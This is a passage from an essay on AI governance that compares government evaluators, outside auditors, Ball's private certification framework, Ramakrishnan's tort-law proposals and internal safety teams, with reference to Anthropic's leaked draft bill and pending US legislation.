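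Government evaluators working inside the firm would have no close equivalent in the professions. They would work for the public and would not depend on the developer for their jobs, which would address two of the differences between testers and lawyers. They would also cover internal testing, which Sharma's licence might not cover. In the meantime, the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer may have a reason to be lenient, as financial auditors do.

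Sceptics doubt that a government can do this well. Sharma argues that technical rules go out of date quickly, that officials cannot match the salaries AI companies pay, and that companies with so much expertise will influence their regulators. Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October, partly supports the last point. Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

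Hashim reads the draft as a victory of business interests over safety, but Anthropic may instead have wanted a bill that could pass. Either way, limits on investors' votes did not make the company ask for the strictest rules, which supports the view that internal structure matters little.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a compromise in which the government would authorise several private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those certified would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. English legal regulation is similar in that one public board oversees several bodies that license law firms, but law firms cannot opt out.

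Ball wants these bodies to supervise the whole firm instead of particular models. He argues that models change almost weekly and that a definition of an advanced model soon goes out of date. Supervising the firm would also cover its internal use of AI and its research practices. The same reasoning led England and Arizona to license law firms as well as lawyers.

Under Ball's plan, some victims would lose the right to sue. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would by contrast have courts let people recover for financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. He would also bring a rule about malfunctioning products into negligence law, so that victims would not always have to identify the exact mistake. A lawsuit may be the only way for people who have no contract with the developer, and no complaints body to turn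 to, to hold it responsible. The conflict between the two proposals is limited, because Ball's protection covers misuse by customers, while Ramakrishnan is concerned with how the model itself behaves.

Even good outside regulation would only set a minimum, and above it the developer would still choose between a cautious release and a profitable one. Regulators also depend on insiders for information. Government evaluators could test a finished model, but they might not be in the meeting where managers cut the testing budget. A protected safety officer could tell them about it. Caputo considers outside regulation necessary but still wants independent safety teams, for reasons like these.

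Internal safeguards could also start sooner. A developer's board could protect its safety staff from dismissal as soon as its next meeting, while Congress has not yet passed the SAFE AI Act. Under that bill, the government could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.
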